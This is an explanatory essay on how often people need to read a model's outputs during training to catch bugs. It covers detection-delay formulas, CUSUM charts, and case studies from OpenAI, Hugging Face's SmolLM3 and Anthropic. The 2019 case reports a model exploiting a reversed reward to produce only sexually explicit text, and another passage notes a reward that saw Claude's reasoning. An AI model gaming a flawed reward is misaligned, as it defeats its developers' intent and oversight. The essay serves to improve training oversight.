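Someone who reads 100 outputs a week will take 10 weeks on average to notice a fault that appears in 0.1% of outputs, and the training run may well be over by then. A fault that appears in 10% of outputs goes unnoticed for about half a week. Reading 1,000 outputs a week would not shorten that time, because the first weekly reading of 100 already finds the fault.

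The formulas assume that a bug starts at a random moment, but many bugs are in the code when the run begins. If the first reading is after T days, the mean delay for those bugs is T/d, half an interval longer than the formulas give. An extra reading soon after launch is therefore more useful than one later in the run, as long as training has had time to change the model by then.

Each reading also has to include some new prompts. If a bug spoils every answer to 1% of prompts, a fixed set of 100 random prompts has a 37% chance of containing none of those, and then no number of readings will reveal the bug. Giving every checkpoint the same prompts makes the answers easier to compare, and a mixture of fixed and new prompts keeps some of that benefit while avoiding the problem.

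### A little often or a lot rarely

A company with a fixed amount of reading time can spread it out or save it up. Let B be the number of outputs it can afford to read per day, so that a reading every T days covers BT outputs. For a small failure rate p, the chance that all of these are sound is close to e^(−BTp). Let x stand for BTp, the average number of failures in one batch. Putting d = 1 − e^(−x) into the formula for the mean delay gives

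mean delay = (1/Bp) × (x/2) coth(x/2),

where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent. The first factor, 1/Bp, is the number of days needed to read 1/p outputs, which is how many it takes on average to meet a failure. The second factor is the penalty for reading in batches. It is close to 1 when x is small and close to x/2 when x is large.

The next table gives the mean delay in days for B = 100.

| Failure rate p | Near-continuous reading | 100 every day | 300 every three days | 700 every week |
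|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.08 | 1.66 | 3.5 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.4 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

How long a rare bug goes unnoticed depends almost entirely on how many outputs the company reads in total. If a bug affects 0.1% of outputs, a weekly batch of 700 has only about a 50% chance of containing a failure, and seven daily batches of 100 have the same chance combined. For a common bug, the total hardly matters because any batch of reasonable size will contain a failure, so the delay depends on how soon someone reads one.

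For small x the penalty is about 1 + x²/12. A batch that contains one failure on average therefore adds only 8% to the delay, but the added delay grows quickly with larger batches. Nobody knows p beforehand, but frequent reading greatly shortens the delay for common bugs and does not lengthen it for rare ones.

At a failure rate of 1%, two-day batches have a shorter mean delay than three-day batches (1.31 days against 1.66) but a longer 95th-percentile delay (3.5 days against 3.0). This is because about 14% of bugs are missed in a batch of 200 outputs and go unnoticed for at least two more days, whereas only 5% are missed in a batch of 300.

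Frequent reading is less attractive if each session takes time to set up. Suppose that loading a checkpoint and generating outputs takes an hour and a half, which is enough time to read 30 outputs at three minutes each. In the same total time, each daily session now covers 70 outputs and each weekly one 670. For a bug that appears in 1% of outputs, the mean delay is 1.5 days with daily sessions and 3.5 with weekly ones. For a bug that appears in 0.1%, the mean delay is 14.3 days with daily sessions and 10.8 with weekly ones, because setup takes almost a third of the daily reader's time. It would make sense to automate the setup before choosing a schedule.

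The formula also ignores the 35 hours it takes to read 700 outputs. If one person spends the whole week reading outputs from Monday's checkpoint, a bug goes unnoticed until a checkpoint contains it and the reader reaches a failure. The first step takes T/2 on average and the second takes 1/(Bp), for a mean delay of 4.5 days if the bug appears in 1% of outputs. A new checkpoint every day would cut this to 1.5 days without any extra reading.

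### Bugs that grow during training

So far we have assumed that the failure rate jumps to its full value at once. But a faulty reward changes the model gradually, so the rate of failures it causes may start near zero and rise as training continues.

Suppose that p rises by g a day and someone reads B outputs a day as they appear. After t days the reader has met Bgt²/2 failures on average, so

chance that the bug is still unnoticed = e^(−Bgt²/2).

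If B = 100 outputs are read each day and the failure rate rises from zero by 0.1 percentage points a day, the probability that the bug is still unnoticed after t days is e^(−t²/20). The median delay is 3.7 days, when the failure rate has reached 0.37%, and the chance of detection reaches 95% by day 7.7.

Extra reading shortens the delay less for a growing bug than for one with a constant rate. The delay is inversely proportional to the square root of B, so halving it takes four times as much reading instead of twice as much. Cadence also matters less than it does for a constant 1% bug. Reading 700 outputs once a week rather than reading daily raises the mean delay only from 4.0 days to 4.9, because daily readings find little in the first few days.

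If training reinforces an existing habit, that habit could grow faster than linearly. For example, if a fault starts in 0.001% of outputs and its frequency doubles every day, reading 100 outputs a day gives a median detection delay of 8.9 days, and reading 400 a day shortens it only to 6.9. Doubling the number of outputs read per day shortens the delay by about one day, the time the bug takes to double. Reading more outputs is therefore not a practical way to catch such a bug early, although by day 11 it affects about 2% of outputs and almost any reader will have seen it.

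### Searching backwards through saved checkpoints

Once a reader has found a bug, the company can find out when it began by testing saved checkpoints, starting with one from the middle of the run. If the bug is there, it began earlier, and if not, it began later. Each test halves the number of candidates, so finding the first affected checkpoint among 64 takes six tests.

A test can miss a rare fault. If the fault affects 1% of outputs, reading 299 without finding a failure clears a checkpoint with 95% confidence. But a mistake at any of the six steps sends the search to the wrong part of the run. Keeping the total risk below 5% requires 477 outputs per test, or at most 2,862 in all. The reader will usually need fewer, because they can stop at the first failure in an affected checkpoint, which takes about 100 outputs on average. By this point the reader also knows what the fault looks like,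 so software can often check the outputs instead.

When a bug's failure rate grows over time, this method finds when failures became common enough to see. In the earlier example, the failure rate two days after the start is 0.2%, and reading 299 outputs has only a 45% chance of revealing a failure. To find when the bug began, it is better to measure the rate at several later checkpoints, where failures are easy to find, and use the trend to estimate when the rate was zero.

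Knowing when the model's behaviour changed narrows down which changes in code or data could have caused it. The cause may be older than the change in behaviour, since an error can be in the reward code from the first day and take a week to affect the outputs. OpenAI looked back through training in this way when it tracked how often its models mentioned goblins.

When developers discover a bug late, they can resume training from the last checkpoint it didn't affect instead of starting again. This works only if they saved checkpoints often and haven't deleted the old ones to free up storage.

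### Reading rollouts between checkpoints

During reinforcement learning, an inspector can also read rollouts, the outputs that the reward function scores. The model produces them continually, so the inspector doesn't have to wait for a checkpoint, which removes the T/2 term from the delay.

Training produces more than enough rollouts to read. Even in 2019, the experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* used about two million rollouts for each model, although people supplied at most 60,000 ratings. If rollouts are stored with the reward and the exact text that the reward code received, an inspector can also look for errors that aren't visible in the answer.

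Rollouts are answers to training tasks, however, and users may ask for different things. If the training tasks are all about programming, a bug that makes casual conversation worse may not show up in the rollouts. Inspectors still need checkpoints to test the model on prompts they choose. They also need them during pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict existing text, because the model generates no text then.

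### Adding up evidence across readings

When a feature such as the word "goblin" also appears in outputs without the bug, one day's count may be high by chance, so an inspector needs to combine counts from several days. Statisticians developed control charts for the same problem in factories, where inspectors check samples from a production line.

The simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, compares each new measurement with a fixed limit. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain that this loses information, because the chart ignores everything that came before. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed keeping a cumulative sum, now usually called CUSUM. After each observation, the method updates a running total W by the rule

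new W = max(0, old W + log[f₁/f₀]),

where f₁ is the probability of the observation if the change has happened and f₀ its probability if it has not. The total tends to fall before the change and rise after it. Because it can't go below zero, a long healthy period doesn't build up a reserve that would hide a later problem. The inspector raises an alarm when W reaches a chosen threshold.

If goblin mentions rise from 0.1% to 0.275% of outputs, and software checks 1,000 new outputs a day, the average daily count rises from 1 to 2.75. By the rule above, each output with a goblin adds 1.01 to the total and each output without one subtracts 0.00175, so the total stays level on a day with about 1.7 goblin outputs. Rounding this to 2 makes the method easy to do by hand. Each day, the total changes by the number of outputs with a goblin minus 2, and resets to zero if it becomes negative. Counts of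 3, 2, 4, 1 and 4 give totals of 1, 1, 3, 2 and 4. An alarm set at 4 goes off on the fifth day, although no single day's count was unusual.

The table compares this version with a limit on each day's count. The calculations use the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and assume the total is zero when the change happens.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect the rise |
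|---|---|---|
| 5 or more in one day | 270 | 6.9 |
| 6 or more in one day | 1,700 | 16.4 |
| Cumulative total of 3 | 150 | 4.1 |
| Cumulative total of 4 | 540 | 5.3 |
| Cumulative total of 5 | 1,900 | 6.6 |

The cumulative rule with a threshold of 5 detects the rise slightly sooner than the daily limit of 5, and its false alarms are about seven times rarer. Each additional point on the threshold delays detection by about 1.3 days and makes false alarms about three and a half times rarer.

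This trade-off between false alarms and delay follows from a general result. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower bound on the average time to a false alarm that grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows roughly in proportion to it. When false alarms are rare, the delay is about |log α|/D, where α is the rate of false alarms and D is the average evidence that each observation provides after the change. In the goblin example D is about 1.03 a day, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 2.2 days to the delay. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no method can improve on this delay in the limit of very rare false alarms, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work.

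The theory measures delay in observations, and cadence converts this into time. *Stochastic Surveillance Strategies for Spatial Quickest Detection* (2012) shows that for evenly spaced readings, the expected delay is the interval multiplied by the expected number of readings. Xie and colleagues simulate a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to see in a plot of the data. Their cumulative sum raises an alarm after 60 observations, which would take two months at one observation a day or one second at 60 a second. The 60 comes from one lucky sequence, and the average for a shift that small would be a few hundred observations. With a lower threshold, the same simulation gives a false alarm long before the shift.

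A Shewhart chart is sometimes a better choice than a cumulative sum. Xie and colleagues also report that, for a given rate of false alarms, the Shewhart chart has the highest chance of detecting a change the moment it occurs, so it suits large, sudden faults. If a sound model never shows the fault, one failure is enough to establish that there is a bug, and there is no need to accumulate evidence.

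Developers want the model to change during training, so a chart that compares each checkpoint with the first will soon raise an alarm about an intended improvement. Checkpoints from an earlier, healthy run make a better baseline, if the inspector compares the two runs at the same stage of training.

### The reversed reward of 2019

Reading a single output would have been enough to detect the best-known reward bug in language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, researchers trained a model to continue passages from books in a positive, happy tone. Paid labelers chose the best of four continuations at a time. Their instructions were to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive.

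After the code change reversed the reward and the language penalty, training favoured the fluent text that labelers disliked most. The model quickly learned to produce only sexually explicit continuations, even when the opening passage was innocent.

The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished. Because the failure rate was near 100%, the chance of detecting the fault, d, was almost 1 even with a single output, so the delay depended only on when somebody next looked. Reading 10,000 outputs the next morning instead of one would not have shortened it. Checking one output an hour during the run would have caught the fault within about an hour of its becoming visible.

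The paper suggests a remedy based on the andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the assembly line. A similar mechanism would have let any labeler stop the training. This implies that labelers were seeing the offensive text while the researchers slept. If so, people were already reading often enough, but they had no way to act on what they read. A monitor that paused the run when explicit text suddenly became common would also have worked overnight.

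In the same project, declines in the quality of the labelers' ratings took longer to notice. When labeling and training happened at the same time, people often noticed these declines only after a run had ended, or well after. By the time quality checks identified a poor labeler, some of that person's ratings might already have influenced the reward.

In one of these cases, the labelers rating models' summaries of Reddit posts seem to have checked mainly for copying, which is quick to judge, and the researchers didn't notice during the run. Afterwards, two of the researchers rated 100 of the queries themselves. They agreed with each other 61% of the time but with the labelers only 38% of the time, where random choices would agree 25% of the time. A check of that size during the run could probably have shown the same gap. The researchers recommend collecting ratings in separate batches, which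 leaves time to inspect each batch before training on it.

### The restart of SmolLM3

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is an unusually open account of how the company trained SmolLM3 and what went wrong. SmolLM3 is a small model with 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The company trained it on 11 trillion tokens over nearly a month, using 384 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation.

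| Fault | What revealed it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Slow data storage and loading | Tokens processed per second | Within hours of the first launch |
| Poorly shuffled training data | A noisier training loss | Before the second launch |
| Identical random seeds | Benchmark scores, compared with an older model | After two days of the second launch |
| Missing system messages in training examples | Trying the model by hand | During later fine-tuning |

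The first two faults showed up in measurements that software takes continuously, so the interval T was close to zero. The third was much less visible. SmolLM3 was too large to train on a single GPU, so the software divided its weights between two. Each part should have started from different random numbers, but an error gave both the same random seed. The model still learned, but less efficiently.

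For two days nothing in the logs looked wrong. The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, kept falling, and benchmark scores kept rising. At around one trillion tokens, the team compared the scores with those of SmolLM2 at the same point in its training. SmolLM2 was ahead, even though it was an older model with only 1.7 billion parameters and a poorer mixture of data.

Reading SmolLM3's outputs would probably not have exposed this fault, because it made the model somewhat weaker without causing any particular kind of failure. Even the benchmarks revealed it only because Hugging Face had kept intermediate results from the earlier run. The company advises anyone training a large model to start such evaluations early and to ask other developers for their intermediate checkpoints.

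The team found the cause within a day. They had tested every other change from SmolLM2, so they mainly suspected the way the model was split across GPUs. They confirmed this by training a smaller model with and without the split. The bug had affected the weights from the first step, which made every checkpoint unusable, so the company restarted training. The discarded run had taken two days on 384 GPUs, or about 18,000 GPU-hours, and its trillion tokens were 9% of the planned total.

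The bug actually went unnoticed for more than two days, because the team had divided the model the same way in its preliminary experiments and the results had seemed reasonable. Those experiments used up to 100 billion tokens each and had no undivided model for comparison, so running more of them would not have revealed the bug.

Reading outputs revealed the fourth fault, which the metrics had missed. The team was fine-tuning the model to follow a system message, an instruction that sets its role for a whole conversation. The evaluation scores looked fine, but the model ignored requests to act as a pirate. An error in the data processing had removed the system message from every training example. Correcting the error did not change the scores, so waiting for the evaluations to reveal it would not have helped.

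Someone who tried a handful of role-playing prompts or read a few of the processed training examples would almost certainly have noticed the bug. Finding it late also wasted little training time, because these fine-tuning experiments took 30 to 90 minutes on eight GPUs. Testing an earlier model by hand had revealed a similar problem, in which the model answered simple greetings with equations because its training data was too scientific. Hugging Face now tells developers to always try their models themselves, even if the evaluations look fine.

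The company also admits that it began fine-tuning before many of its evaluations were ready. Its long-document test became available only a few days before the release, so a fault that only that test could detect could have gone unnoticed for nearly the whole project.

### Delays of weeks and months

Other faults have lasted much longer. Anthropic's misrouting fault began on August 5, 2025, and the company deployed the first fix on September 4. If one in ten misrouted replies had been visibly worse, someone reading 100 random replies a day would have needed 12.5 days on average to find the first visibly worse reply at the initial misrouting rate. The error that passed Claude's reasoning to its reward code lasted even longer and affected three models. For anyone who read only the answers, d was probably close to zero, in which case changing the cadence would not have helped.

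OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality about four months after its first count of goblins, and GPT-5.5 entered training before the company found the cause. Reading outputs more often would have done little to shorten this delay, because the first count hadn't alarmed the company.
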